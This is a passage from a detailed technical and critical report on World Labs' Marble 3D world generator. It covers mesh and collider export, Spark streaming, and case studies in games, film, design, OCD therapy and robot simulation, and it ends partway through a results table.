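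2. They marked the outline of each object in the pictures, and joined fragments that belonged to the same object.
3. They used the rendered depth to work out roughly where each object stood in 3D.
4. They gave the pictures, outlines and positions to a model that generates object meshes.

The system needed no extra training for this, which suggests that the method could work on other Marble worlds. But one example doesn't show how often it would succeed. A second generative model produces the objects, so a chair's hidden back may come from that model instead of Marble.

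Splats are also poorly suited to collisions, because a physics engine needs an exact surface boundary and a splat fades out gradually. Researchers who build simulators therefore usually keep two copies of the scene. *Habitat-GS* (2026), a simulator for robots learning to navigate, renders the scene from splats but uses a separate mesh to determine where a robot can go. *Mirage2Matter* (2026) likewise uses splats for display and meshes for contact. Marble's collider mesh serves the same purpose.

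World Labs doesn't explain how it makes the collider. *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026), a paper about another world generator, describes one method. That generator divides the scene into small cubes and adds up how dense the splats are in each, using the rule for how light dims in a murky liquid. It wraps a watertight surface around the cubes that count as full and merges this with another surface layer. Then it keeps only the largest connected pieces of the cube surface, reduces the number of triangles and smooths the result. If Marble does something similar, a hanging lamp or a thin table leg could easily disappear, and sharp corners would become rounder.

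When the automatic collider isn't good enough, a user can build one by hand. World Labs' *Collider Builder* presents a browser tool for placing boxes, spheres and cylinders over the splats and exporting them as a mesh. A dozen boxes might be enough for a kitchen, and they would give a cleaner tabletop than a mesh made from blurry splats. Building a collider for a cave this way would be tedious.

### What conversion loses

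Marble's high-quality mesh is meant for viewing, and World Labs says it is designed to match the look of the splats as closely as possible. Making one should take about an hour, but World Labs' *Mesh export* advises users to come back after several hours. Each user can request up to four of these meshes an hour, and only for worlds they own.

The conversion has to replace millions of soft, overlapping splats with a single hard surface. World Labs warns of holes, uneven surfaces and stray lumps ("floaters"), mostly in thin or complicated structures, transparent or reflective materials, the sky, and areas that the input views didn't cover well. Splats handle most of these well. Half-transparent splats can easily imitate a glass jar, for example, but a converter has to determine whether the jar has a surface. An ordinary texture or vertex colour also gives each point a single colour, so highlights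 that moved with the viewer would stay in one place.

The shape may also be inaccurate because the blending formula favours splats that produce the right colour at each pixel, whether or not they lie on the real surface. A slightly misplaced splat can look right from several sides if its colour changes with the viewing angle. Viewers won't notice, but a mesh converter may turn the misplaced splats into a bump.

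World Labs suggests comparing the two high-quality meshes, because their faults can appear in different places. The textured mesh wraps images around its triangles, so a small pattern can fit inside one large triangle. The vertex-coloured mesh blends the colours at each triangle's corners, so it needs many small triangles to show the same pattern.

Converting a mesh to splats loses different information. Software can cover a mesh with splats, but a plain splat file can't store the mesh's connected surfaces, separate objects or material settings. A studio that has both versions of a world should keep both.

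### Scale, floor and axes

Early Marble exports often arrived in other programs at the wrong size or upside down. According to its release notes, World Labs switched the default axes for exported splats and meshes on 11 December 2025 from the OpenCV convention, where y points down, to the OpenGL convention, where y points up. However, the export specifications still give OpenCV as the default. The release notes also list changes made on 1 January 2026, when World Labs let users choose between the two conventions and began to scale exports roughly to real-world units and place them on the ground.

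In *World Labs Releases Marble Update*, Rubloff expected this to save manual adjustment, especially in robotics and in virtual and augmented reality. A robot arm needs a kitchen counter of the correct height, while a film artist can resize the kitchen until it looks right. However, World Labs itself says "roughly" and publishes no error range.

Programmers who download worlds through the World API still have to make the conversion themselves. Those files come in arbitrary units with OpenCV axes, and World Labs' *Rendering Marble SPZ files in third-party engines* gives the procedure. With the sample values there, a scale factor of 1.23 and a ground offset of 0.42, it works like this for a splat at y = −1:

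1. Multiply by the scale factor, which gives −1.23 metres.
2. Subtract the ground offset, which gives −1.65.
3. Turn the axes so that y points up, which puts the splat 1.65 metres above the floor.

The program also has to multiply each splat's size by 1.23. Otherwise the splats would move apart without growing, leaving gaps between them. Many splat files store sizes as logarithms, and for those the program has to add the logarithm of 1.23 instead. It is easy to multiply the logarithms by mistake, which would distort every splat in the world.

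### Video and enhanced video

Marble can also export a video of a world. In Studio's Record mode, the user places the camera at several points, sets the timing and previews the path between them. Marble then renders the splats from each camera position along that exact path and saves the result as an MP4.

The user can then press Enhance. At launch, World Labs said this could add detail, remove artifacts and introduce movement while keeping to the camera path and the structure of the world. Its examples show smoke above a chimney, flickering flames and flowing water. *Record*, World Labs' guide to the tool, describes it more modestly as better lighting, colour grading and visual effects.

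The smoke exists only in the video, not in the downloaded splats, because Enhance edits the footage after Marble has rendered it. The 3D file could contain a still grey cloud above the chimney but not drifting smoke, because each splat has a fixed position. If the user films the house again from the other side, Enhance has to generate new smoke, which may not match the first. A mismatch would be awkward in a scene that cuts between two cameras, though it doesn't matter for a single establishing shot.

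One way to store movement in 3D is to save a new set of splats for every frame. *GS-NFS* gives a size of 236 MB for a frame of a million splats, so 30 frames a second would come to about 7 GB of uncompressed data per second. Animating the splats with code in Spark would keep the file small, but a programmer has to write the effect.

World Labs warns that Studio loses both the enhanced video and the camera path when the user leaves the page, so users need to download the video before then.

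### How Spark 2.0 streams large worlds

World Labs built Spark, an open-source splat renderer, because existing web renderers couldn't do what Marble needed. According to *Streaming 3DGS worlds on the web*, those renderers could draw only one splat object correctly at a time. When a scene has two objects, sorting each one's splats separately makes the objects look pasted over each other. Spark puts the splats of all objects into one list, sorts it from back to front and draws it.

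An ordinary Marble world has about 2 million splats at full size, which is within the 1 to 5 million that World Labs estimates most consumer devices can draw smoothly. A large composition can have many times more, and its download could exceed a gigabyte. Spark 2.0, released in April 2026, handles such compositions by drawing distant things in less detail and fetching only the data needed for the current view.

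It first arranges the splats in a tree. Software merges neighbouring splats into a larger one with roughly their combined shape and colour, then merges the larger ones, and continues until a single splat represents the whole object. For each view, Spark starts with this one blurry splat and works down:

1. It takes the splat that looks largest on the screen.
2. If that splat is smaller than a pixel, or has no finer version, Spark keeps it.
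3. Otherwise Spark replaces it with the smaller splats from which it was made.
4. It repeats this until another replacement would exceed the number of splats that the device can handle.

In a castle courtyard, the stones beside the viewer would get most of the splats, while a distant tower might get a few hundred. Spark also gives more splats to the centre of the view than to the edges or the area behind the camera. As the viewer walks towards the tower, its splats split into finer ones a few at a time, which avoids the sudden jump of swapping one complete model for another.

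The usual file formats don't suit this method. PLY stores one whole splat after another, so a viewer can show them as they arrive, but the files are very large. SPZ is compact, but it stores all the positions first, then all the opacities and so on, so no splat is complete until the entire file has arrived. World Labs designed a third format, RAD, which compresses splats in chunks of about 64,000. The first chunk contains the largest merged splats, so a coarse version of the world appears almost immediately. Spark then requests the chunks that would most improve the current view, and shows the coarser splats until they arrive.

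Spark keeps at most 16 million splats in graphics memory and discards the least recently used chunks to make room. The developer James Kane built the browser game *Starspeed* with Marble, Spark and other tools. It has more than 100 million splats, so less than a sixth of them can be in memory at once.

World Labs' post contains demonstrations but no table of frame rates or loading times. Spark is open source and the demonstrations run in a browser, so readers can try them on their own devices. Readers can't test most of the company's other claims themselves.

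### The argument of "3D as code"

Six weeks before Spark 2.0, World Labs published *3D as code* (2026), an essay on why it wants AI to produce 3D files. The essay compares these files to computer programs. Someone who needs to sort a million numbers is better off asking a language model for a sorting program than pasting in the numbers and asking for the sorted list, because people can read the program, test it, store it and run it again with the same result.

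A frame generator is like a model that sorts data itself, while a model that produces a 3D scene is like one that writes a sorting program. People can open and correct the scene in tools they already know, and a game engine or robot simulator can use it without access to the model. In the essay's terms, 3D is the code, newer representations such as splats are the programming language, and simulation engines are the chips that run it.

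The essay's strongest example contrasts kicking a ball with deleting a wall. The kick happens inside the world and should obey physics, while the deletion is a change made by the world's author. A frame generator receives both as the same kind of input. With a separate 3D scene and physics engine, the author can change the wall in the file, let the engine move the ball, and replay the kick from the same starting point.

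World Labs extends the argument to machines that work together. One program might mark where a robot should go while another marks areas it must not enter. Two different AI models can't easily exchange their internal numbers, and words describe geometry inefficiently, so a shared 3D format is the natural choice. World Labs still allows for mixed systems, in which learned models generate and interpret scenes and conventional software handles the parts with strict rules.

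The argument is good for reuse. A Marble kitchen already works in a browser, in Blender and in NVIDIA's simulator, and none of them has to run Marble. But a splat file meets only some of the essay's other requirements for a shared format, which are that it be precise, compact, inspectable and manipulable. Nobody can open a list of two million splats and find the chair in the way that a programmer can open a source file, find the line that sets a price and change it.

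A Marble splat file is closer to a compiled program, which runs on many machines but is hard to change by hand. The simple blocks that users arrange in Chisel are more like source code, since anyone can see which block is the bed and move it. After users move a block, Marble has to generate the world again, just as a programmer has to recompile a program after changing the code. But a compiler follows the source exactly, while World Labs promises only that Marble will follow the blocks loosely.

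## Use in games, film, design and science

Splat files are hard to edit by hand, and most accounts of how people fit them into games, films or floor plans come from World Labs. The company's online showcase, *Marble Labs*, lists 17 case studies. Six are mostly about film and design images, six are about interactive worlds, and five are about simulation, which for World Labs also includes architecture and therapy.

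Many of the people in these case studies are World Labs' partners or sell products that use Marble, and the summaries all describe successes. World Labs doesn't say how many projects it chose the 17 from, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The list of other software is often the most informative part of a case study, because it shows how much of the work Marble didn't do.

### Games and virtual reality

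The developer Daniel Skaale wanted to see how much of a virtual-reality game he could make from splats. World Labs' *Splat World* (2025) describes the result, a first-person experience set in a realistic house and a surreal, brightly coloured place. Skaale made concept images in the image generator Midjourney, turned them into rooms with Marble, corrected them in the panorama editor and joined them in the composer. He then moved the rooms into Unity, a game engine, and wrote his own tools in the programming language C#.

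Those tools add interaction, which a Marble file lacks. When a player touches or shoots at a surface, the splats ripple, break apart or dissolve. World Labs doesn't explain how the code does this, but each splat is a short list of numbers, so the method may be simple. A script could find every splat within half a metre of the impact, push those splats outwards and lower their opacity over a second, and the player would see a hole open in the wall. Splats may suit this effect better than a mesh, which is harder to dissolve because its triangles share corners.

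Detecting the impact is harder, since splats have no exact surface. Skaale may have used Marble's collider mesh or his own shapes, but World Labs doesn't specify which. The tools also change the lighting during play, though sunlight already in the splats would be hard to remove.

Performance matters more in a headset than on a monitor, because the software must draw the scene for both eyes, and a stuttering picture can make people feel sick. Skaale laid out each environment on a grid of 10 by 10 metres and measured the load on the graphics chip to keep the number of splats down. He tested mostly on a Meta Quest 3 headset connected to a computer, but also on the headset alone. World Labs reports smooth performance in both cases but gives no frame rates or splat counts.

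One of Skaale's next aims was to fit in more splats for larger and more detailed places, so he had probably run into a limit. If 10 by 10 metres was the full size of an environment, it was small for a game. *WorldGen* gives about 50 by 50 metres for scenes from Meta's competing system, which is 25 times the area. (World Labs' wording would also fit a larger environment made of 10-metre squares.)

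*ICARE* is a browser game in which the player follows Icarus through dream landscapes and returns lost tools to historical figures such as Leonardo da Vinci and Frida Kahlo. The studio WithLore made it in collaboration with World Labs, with a core team of three. Marble generated the environments and Spark 2.0 streamed them to the browser, according to World Labs' *How WithLore Built ICARE* (2026). The team used conventional 3D graphics for the characters, props, terrain, visual effects and interface, and built the gameplay systems separately.

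Terrain is a little surprising on that list, since Marble makes landscapes. World Labs doesn't give a reason. The most likely one is that players walk on the ground, so it needs an exact surface, which a conventional mesh provides. If so, Marble supplied the scenery in *ICARE*, and WithLore built nearly everything that a player can stand on, talk to or pick up.

World Labs published both of these accounts and helped make one of the games, so neither is independent. Outside reports are less detailed. UploadVR had reservations about quality but called Marble's speed and range of inputs unprecedented. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) write as practitioners in *Dream Machine*. Peter Woodbridge runs DreamLab, a studio of about fifty people in the north-west of England that works in games, film and immersive media and has had test access to Marble since October 2025. DreamLab uses AI tools in live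 production, and Woodbridge's verdict on them is mixed: "I have built things with these tools and I have watched them break."

### An independent study of text prompts

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *From Prompts to Worlds* (Pyae, 2026), a study of 24 ordinary users that Pyae calls the first empirical study of a commercial text-to-3D platform. The participants, mostly students, knew tools like ChatGPT well but had little experience of virtual reality. Each had 30 to 45 minutes to create any world they liked in Marble from text prompts and refine it until they were satisfied or wanted to stop. They thought aloud while a researcher took notes.

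Participants easily got the theme and mood they wanted. They asked for a concert stage, a modern house in a tree like a bird's nest, and an AI robot praying to Buddha, and Marble usually captured the idea and added fitting details. They had much more trouble controlling how many things appeared and where. One participant asked for a single table and some sofas, with three people sitting on a sofa at night, and didn't reliably get that number or arrangement. World Labs advises against including people in image prompts, so part of this request was unlikely to work anyway. Another participant added details to a prompt and saw no change in the second world.

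Many participants knew what they wanted to fix but stopped before fixing it. Some couldn't find the prompt box or the button for reusing an earlier prompt. Worlds usually took 8 to 16 minutes to generate, and a few took more than 30, compared with World Labs' estimate of about five. At the usual speed, a 45-minute session has room for two to five worlds if none of it is spent looking around them. One participant missed the notice that a world was ready, and another became sleepy while waiting.

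Pyae also found that participants felt present in a world at moments when it matched what they had imagined, but the feeling didn't last. This is weak evidence about virtual reality, because everyone used a desktop or laptop screen.

Pyae attributes the trouble with layout to language itself, which describes atmosphere well and geometry badly, rather than to a lack of skill. That seems right, but participants could use only text, so the study didn't test Chisel or prompts with several images, which World Labs offers for this problem. It also had no comparison group of professional level designers, who might have written better spatial instructions. At least some sessions took place before Marble 1.1 came out in April 2026, since one participant chose a Christmas scene because it was Christmas Day. Waiting times and the interface may have improved since then.

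The professionals in World Labs' case studies also seem to prefer pictures to text. Skaale and the filmmaker Joshua Kerr both started from pictures.

### One short film, from panorama to finished shot

As a child, Kerr made a zombie film with friends on the street where he lived. World Labs' *From Backyard to Blockbuster* (2025) describes how he went back to the same street to make it again with Marble:

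1. Kerr took a 360-degree panorama of the street with an iPhone.
2. He used Gemini, Google's AI model, to fill the picture with wrecked cars, crumbling buildings and tentacles, and refined the result in Photoshop.
3. He gave the finished picture to Marble, which turned it into a 3D world.
4. He explored this world to plan his camera angles, as a director would scout a location.
5. He filmed the live action outdoors in daylight with Jetset, an app from the company Lightcraft. While he filmed, the phone's screen showed the performance set in the ruined street.
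6. He used another AI tool, Beeble, to change the daylight in the footage to night.
7. He combined everything in the game engine Unreal and added 3D zombies, fire and destruction.
8. He adjusted the colours in DaVinci Resolve, an editing program, and gave the film the look of an old VHS tape.

Marble did only the third step. Its input was a flat picture of the ruined street, which had a single viewpoint. Marble turned the picture into a 3D scene where Kerr could move the camera, which made the following steps possible.

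For such a shot, the software has to track the real camera's position and direction and draw the 3D world from the same viewpoint. If the phone moves half a metre to the left, the nearest wreck should shift across the picture more than the houses behind it. HTC sells hardware for this kind of tracking, and World Labs' *From Image to Immersive* (2025) describes its use with Marble.

### Does a fixed scene keep a film consistent?

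Video generators tend to change the set between takes, for example by moving a window or lighting the scene from another side. World Labs' *Framing Worlds* (2025) argues that filmmakers can avoid this by using a Marble world as a set. This holds for any image that software draws directly from the stored splats, because the window can't move between takes and the filmmaker controls exactly where the camera goes.

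However, the main example in that case study only partly works this way. Tim Simmons, who makes videos as Theoretically Media, used Marble for *Alarm*, a 48-second film about someone who refuses to get out of bed. Simmons walked through a space-station world, chose angles and exported stills. He created the character in Midjourney and placed it in the stills with two image-editing tools, Nano Banana and Reve. He then animated the stills with Veo 3, Google's video generator, and reran it when he didn't like the motion or timing.

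Marble's fixed scene guaranteed only the still from which each shot began. The image editors could have altered the background when they added the character, and nothing in this workflow forced Veo 3's video to match the geometry of the space station. If the camera turned towards a wall outside the still, Veo 3 would have had to generate a new one, even though Marble had already made that wall.

The same limit applies to camera control. Simmons could choose the opening view of each shot precisely, but the video generator produced the camera movement. Recording a camera path in Marble would have given him exact movement, but the scene itself would have been still.

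This is still an improvement on prompting every shot separately, because the shots all start from pictures of the same place. World Labs reports good continuity between them, and a short film with brief shots gives the generator little time to drift. But the case study has no version of *Alarm* made without Marble, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was. Simmons describes a different benefit, which is that walking around the set led him to angles he would never have thought to ask for in a prompt.

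The game animator Henrik "Rik" Vasquez used Marble for a longer project, the twelve-episode series of shorts *Cryptid Worlds*. He stitched four Marble scenes into one file and reused it as a stage, then composed scenes with the video generators Runway, Pika and Sora. His episodes presumably have the same weakness as *Alarm* wherever a video generator redrew the background. A fixed scene also doesn't keep a character's face the same from one shot to the next, so Simmons used reference pictures of the character from all sides.

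### Marble on LED stages

The claim about consistency is more convincing on an LED stage, where actors perform in front of large screens that show the background. The background shifts as the camera moves, so it looks like a real place with depth, and no video generator has to redraw it afterwards.

World Labs filmed its own launch video on an LED stage, using worlds made with Marble. World Labs' *Bringing Marble to Life* (2025) describes how the virtual-production team at Pixomondo loaded the splats into Unreal and adjusted their scale, depth and lighting for the stage. The crew made hundreds of worlds over a few weeks and filmed dozens of scenes, so it probably discarded many worlds, although some scenes may have used several. Discarding them was practical because each took only minutes to generate. An LED stage also helps hide Marble's weaknesses, because the camera stays on the stage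 floor and never gets close to blurry areas such as the back of a distant table.

The best evidence from film and television so far is the true-crime series *Harlan Coben's Final Twist*, which premiered on CBS on 7 January 2026, according to Coben's website. Broadcasting this work to a general audience is a stricter test than a demonstration made for World Labs' launch.

The series needed backgrounds of real crime scenes, many of which had changed or disappeared. World Labs' *From Archive to Production* (2026) explains how the company Promise recreated ten of them. Promise often had only a few old photographs, sometimes dark, blurred or taken from a single position. It restored these with AI and used Marble to turn them into 3D worlds. Artists then filled in missing parts of each world, refined the geometry, improved materials and textures, and corrected inconsistencies. Coben stood in front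 of the result on an LED stage.

Marble gave the artists a rough 3D version of the place, which they repaired to bring it up to broadcast quality. World Labs calls Marble's output here "the starting point, not the finished product". The company doesn't report how many hours the repairs took.

In a programme about a real murder, unlike in a zombie film, a viewer might take an invented doorway for a fact about the case. World Labs writes that Marble preserved the spatial relationships of the original scene, but Marble can only preserve what the photographs contain. The AI restoration may have added details, Marble made up whatever was out of view, and the artists changed the lighting and atmosphere to suit the director. World Labs doesn't mention whether the programme tells viewers which parts are reconstructions.

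### How much time projects save

Li made the largest claim, saying on Lenny's Podcast (2025) that the artists and directors who worked on the launch film had told her Marble "cut our production time by 40X". She added that it had to, because they had only one month.

Taken literally, this would mean that the film would otherwise have taken 40 months, which is hard to believe for a marketing video. World Labs itself claims only that weeks of modelling and texturing on the same production were reduced to days, perhaps a five- to tenfold saving. Both claims could be true if the figure of 40 refers to a single task, such as an artist building a set in an hour instead of a 40-hour week. Acting, lighting and editing would still take as long as before.

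*ICARE* provides the most useful figure because it covers a whole project and includes a baseline. WithLore made the game in roughly two months and estimates that a project of similar scope would have taken closer to a year with its previous methods. That is about a sixfold reduction in time, but the baseline is the studio's own estimate and the reduction isn't all due to Marble. World Labs also lists the AI programming tools Codex and Claude Code, as well as AI tools for voices and music. Because the game has custom gameplay systems, the programming tools alone could account for much of the difference.

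World Labs reports that preparing the environment for Kerr's film took minutes of generation instead of days of modelling. This leaves out the time Kerr spent in Gemini and Photoshop on the panorama of a ruined street that Marble worked from. World Labs gives no figures for time saved on *Splat World* or *Final Twist*, and no budget for any of these projects. The projects may well have saved money, but nobody has shown how much.

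### Architecture and interiors

World Labs' *Reframing Space* (2025) describes two design tools that incorporate Marble. Fenestra is a web-based workspace where architects and interior designers can turn a sketch or a board of material samples into a world and explore it beside the original drawings. Interior AI is an app for the general public. A homeowner photographs a living room, picks a new style and walks through the redesigned room in 3D.

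World Labs also quotes Nikos Michelis, an associate at the architecture firm SHoP, who expects the technology to "drastically reduce the communication gap" between designers and clients. But Michelis was looking forward to using it in the firm's work, so the quotation doesn't show that the firm had used it. The claim that Fenestra's integration cuts the time between concept and visualisation from hours or days to minutes is plausible for a first impression, but World Labs doesn't describe how anyone measured it.

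Whether Marble is accurate enough depends on the job. Latent Space's *After LLMs*, a summary of an interview with Li and Johnson, lists kitchen remodels among Marble's current uses. A world is probably accurate enough for deciding whether dark green cupboards would make the kitchen gloomy, but ordering the cupboards requires more accuracy. World Labs has published no measurements of dimensional accuracy. If a world were, for example, 5% too large, a 3-metre wall would appear as 3.15 metres, and a cupboard could seem to fit when it doesn't. Anyone who needs exact dimensions still has to measure the room and draw it in conventional design software, such as that made by Autodesk, a World Labs investor.

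Marble also can't show architects how much sunlight a room will get. World Labs promises that they can "explore light and proportion dynamically", and they can move around in the light Marble has generated. But they can't move the sun to see whether a kitchen is bright at breakfast, because the light is part of the splats' colours. If they asked for a morning version, Marble would generate plausible morning light without calculating how much sun comes through a north-facing window. An architect who relied on it could promise a client a sunny kitchen that turns out to be dark.

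Invented walls and windows are less of a risk for homeowners, who know their own living room and will notice, than for clients looking at a building that doesn't exist yet, because those clients have nothing to compare it with.

### Science and health

In its February 2026 funding announcement, World Labs named "scientific discovery" among the things its world models would revolutionise. Li's essay had also listed science and medicine among the later uses of spatial intelligence. So far, none of the 17 case studies in the company's showcase is about a scientific discovery, and only one is about health.

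World Labs' *Immersive Exposure* (2025) describes how researchers at the Champalimaud Foundation in Portugal use Marble to create virtual scenes for treating obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). A standard treatment is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face a situation that makes them anxious and practise not giving in to the compulsion. Someone with a fear of contamination might look at a filthy sink and then not wash their hands. Therapists can't easily provide the right situation for every patient, so the researchers use Marble to generate scenes from short descriptions from therapy. They were preparing a clinical trial with clinicians at the foundation and at King's College London.

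This suits Marble well because the sink only has to look disgusting to one particular person, and Pyae's participants found mood the easiest thing to get. The sink doesn't need running water or exact dimensions.

The following month, ISRCTN (2025), a registry of clinical studies, listed a trial that fits this description. It is called DIVE-OCD, with the Champalimaud Foundation as sponsor and both institutions as study centres. Neither the entry nor the abstract of the protocol, *Developing immersive virtual exposures for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, mentions Marble. Under the protocol, the researchers generate an image from text, convert it into a Gaussian splat environment and show the result in a headset or on a wide screen. This is very probably the trial that World Labs announced, although the researchers could have switched to another generator.

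The plan was to divide 45 adults with moderate to extremely severe OCD randomly into three equal groups:

- one group sees scenes related to their own fears in a headset;
- another sees such scenes on a large screen;
- the third sees neutral scenes in a headset.

Everyone also has two sessions with a therapist, with five daily sessions using the technology in between. A clinician reviews the scenes before the patient sees them. This is a sensible precaution because the generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, and an unplanned detail might upset a patient more than a planned one.

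Comparing the headset groups can help show whether the frightening content has an effect, and comparing the headset with the screen can show whether immersion adds anything. But no group sees virtual scenes built by hand, so the trial can't show whether AI-generated scenes work better or worse than those. King's College London gives the trial's aims as feasibility and safety, and it isn't designed to establish that the treatment works. Its main measures are how many patients enrol and finish, how many sessions they complete, whether they find the method acceptable and whether it harms them. The planned completion date was 30 June 2026. The registry entry, last edited in December 2025, contains no results.

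Li said on Lenny's Podcast that a team of psychologists had contacted World Labs because they wanted to study how psychiatric patients' brains respond to different surroundings, such as messy and clean rooms. She didn't name the team or report any findings.

An experiment of this kind would need two rooms identical apart from the mess. If the researchers tidied the room in the panorama, Marble would generate a new world, in which the ceiling might be lower or the corners blurrier, and patients could be reacting to those changes instead of the tidying. The researchers would have to check each pair of worlds for other differences, or build both from the same Chisel layout and hope that Marble follows it closely. Building the rooms by hand would be slower but would avoid the problem.

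So far, few published studies outside robotics use Marble worlds as stimuli or test settings. Pyae studied Marble itself. WorldSculpt uses one Marble world to test its method for separating objects. If DIVE-OCD uses Marble, it would be the first of these studies to use generated worlds with patients.

### Jobs, authorship and quality

Film and game workers have objected to generative AI in general far more than to Marble. Woodbridge and O'Hare describe several of these disputes. When a company presented the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood in September 2025, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA said she was "not an actor" but a character generated by a computer program trained on the work of countless professional performers. Almost 800 creators later signed a declaration that included the line "Stealing our work is not innovation."

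An environment artist could make the same complaint about Marble. If Marble can produce a castle courtyard in a certain style, it may have learned that style from artists who were never asked or paid. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the training data.

When the British government asked for views on copyright and AI, 88% of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations that answered through its online portal wanted AI companies to always license the work they train on. Only 3% supported the government's preferred plan, under which creators would have to opt out. People who answer a consultation tend to have strong feelings about it, so these figures may not represent all creators. In a survey of 16,000 creators by Adobe, which sells AI tools, 86% said they already used generative AI. Woodbridge and O'Hare point out that both figures can be true, since someone can use these tools every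 day and still think their makers should pay for the training material.

On quality, the same book cites Charles Cecil, who runs the game studio Revolution Software and has called AI "an expensive mistake". Woodbridge also argues that audiences reject AI-generated work that falls below their minimum standard. This is consistent with the production of *Final Twist*, in which Promise's artists had to repair Marble's worlds before they were fit for television.

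On Lenny's Podcast, Li accepted that AI will affect jobs and said that the outcome is up to people. She also said that everybody has a role in AI and that no technology should take away human dignity. She advised young artists to embrace AI as a tool ("In fact, embrace Marble"), because each has a unique way of telling stories that the world still needs.

Li's answer is fair for a director like Kerr, who now has a ruined street he could never have afforded to build. It is less comforting to the people who used to build such streets. They mostly do modelling and texturing, often for somebody else's story, and World Labs advertises that this work now takes days instead of weeks. Li's answer also doesn't address payment for training data.

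World Labs presents Marble as a complement to artists rather than a replacement in its account of *Final Twist*. Artists clearly did a lot of work on that series, but World Labs doesn't report how many artists Promise employed or how many it would have needed without Marble.

The two sides can interpret the figures for *ICARE* differently. If the same three people would otherwise have worked for a year, Marble and the other AI tools removed about 30 months of paid work. But a small studio might never have found the money for a year of development, in which case the tools created six months of work. The more common outcome will depend on whether studios use the savings to make more games and films or to make the same number with fewer people. The project reports contain no employment figures that would help to answer this.

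## Use in robotics

A robot that has to learn to pack boxes needs examples of robots packing boxes, with the camera images and the arm's movements recorded together. The internet is a huge archive of text, but nothing comparable exists for robots. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) explains why such recordings are expensive. Someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, deal with failures and maintain the machine. Ordinary video is plentiful, but it doesn't systematically cover the objects, robots and kinds of failure that matter. (It also doesn't record how hard a hand is gripping.)

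Testing is slow for the same reasons. A policy is the trained program that turns a robot's camera images into movements. A team that wants to try ten versions of a policy 100 times each has to supervise 1,000 attempts. World Labs' case study *Generating the World Layer* (2025) claims that testing has replaced training as the limiting factor. The study is about Lightwheel, which builds simulation and testing tools for robots, so both partners have a commercial interest in the claim.

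A simulator makes training and testing robots cheaper. It can reset a kitchen instantly, run many kitchens at once and record the exact position of every object. But a policy trained this way eventually has to work on a real robot, and it may have learned things that are true only in the simulator.

### What a simulator needs besides appearance

Suppose a robot with two fingers lifts a pan by its rim. Each finger presses with a force N, and friction holds the pan as long as

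2μN ≥ mg

where μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the mass of the pan and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 1-kilogram pan weighs about 9.8 newtons. If the simulator sets μ to 0.5, a policy can learn to press with 12 newtons, because the grip then supports 2 × 0.5 × 12 = 12 newtons. If the real pan is greasy and μ is only 0.25, the same grip supports 6 newtons and the pan falls. The two pans may look identical.

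A Marble world supplies the look of a room and a rough version of its solid surfaces. Users have to bring nearly everything else.

| What the simulator needs | What a Marble world supplies | What users add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance | Splats | Conversion to the simulator's format |
| Collision surfaces | A coarse collider mesh | A flat floor or worktop where precision matters |
| Separate movable objects | None | Models from other sources |
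| Joints, such as hinges and drawer runners | None | Models with working joints |
| Mass and friction | None | Values for each object and surface |
| Correct scale | A rough estimate | Measurements, or a correction by eye |
| Robot, sensors and task | None | All three |

In a kitchen generated by Marble, a cupboard is part of the same mesh as the wall, so a simulated robot can bump into it but can't open it.

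### From a prompt to a robot in a simulator

World Labs' robotics case study, published on Marble's launch day, describes how two researchers filled these gaps. For the kitchen demonstration, Abhishek Joshi loaded Marble's collision mesh into the physics engine MuJoCo and set up the arm and its task in RoboSuite, a toolkit for robot-arm tasks. According to World Labs, he then steered the arm through the task, exported the recording to the 3D program Blender, and rendered it there with Marble's splats.

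The photorealistic images were rendered after the physics simulation had finished. This works for making training recordings, because the arm's movements are already fixed. It wouldn't work for testing a policy that has to react to what it sees, because the simulator would need to render the splats while the robot moves.

Researcher Hang Yin used a setup that draws Marble's splats live. Yin converted the splats and the collider mesh to USD, the scene format of NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, and loaded both into the simulator. In a Marble house, a four-legged ANYmal robot walked around obstacles and inspected the furniture while a Spot robot inspected the kitchen. In a Marble warehouse, a UR10 arm stacked bins. Marble generated the warehouse and its layout, and Yin added the arm, the conveyor belt and the boxes by hand.

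In NVIDIA's tutorial for this route, the user manually adds a flat ground plane, partly to provide a smooth surface for collisions, and rotates the kitchen until its wall tiles line up with the plane. After rotating the collider mesh 90 degrees to match the splats, the user adds a wheeled Nova Carter robot and drives it with the keyboard to check that it stays on the floor and stops at the counters. NVIDIA estimates that the whole process takes a few hours, which is still much faster than modelling a kitchen from scratch.

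The demonstrations in the case study show that Marble's files work in two common simulators. World Labs also lists "improved sim-to-real transfer" among the results of Joshi's and Yin's work, but every robot in the case study is simulated, so nothing was transferred to a real one.

The Lightwheel case study also gives no success rates for any robot. Lightwheel turned single 360-degree images or a few casual photographs into Marble worlds, then added its own objects, robots, tasks and scoring. World Labs calls the results digital cousins, a term from Stanford researchers for environments that resemble a real place but, unlike digital twins, don't copy it exactly. This is a sensible use of Marble, which invents whatever the camera missed, because testing a robot in hundreds of plausible kitchens doesn't require any of them to match a real one. The case study reports that building an environment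 now takes minutes instead of weeks.

### A test on real robots

*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training in Marble worlds improves real robots, and is the best published evidence so far. Most of its authors are at Peking University, but one is at Lightwheel, World Labs' partner, so the study isn't entirely independent.

Their system starts with a 360-degree panorama of a real room, from which Marble makes splats and a collision mesh. It then prepares the scene for a robot:

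1. Software finds the worktop and fits a flat plane to it. The method, RANSAC, tries many planes through a few random points and keeps the one that most of the surface lies close to. The system then flattens the collision mesh until its bumps are no more than 1 centimetre high.
2. Printed markers and a calibration procedure bring the camera, the robot and the worktop into one coordinate system at the correct scale.
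3. The system rebuilds simple objects, such as cups, from pictures. It takes microwaves, cloth and other complicated objects from a library of models with working joints and materials.
4. A language model writes editing prompts, and Marble uses them to produce cousins of the room with different styles, textures, lighting and layouts. The system discards cousins whose workspace is unusable or that look too similar.
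5. Scripted movements perform the task in each scene and produce the training recordings, so nobody has to steer the robot.

In the main experiment, the researchers used two small SO-101 arms under an overhead camera. The tasks were putting tableware on a plate, opening a microwave and folding a cloth. They trained the same kind of policy on different mixtures of recordings and tried each version 20 times per task and condition, in rooms or with objects that weren't in the training data. The table gives the average success on the real robot.

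| Training recordings | New rooms | New objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 real | 33% | 27% |
| 50 simulated in a copy of the real room | 33% | 25% |
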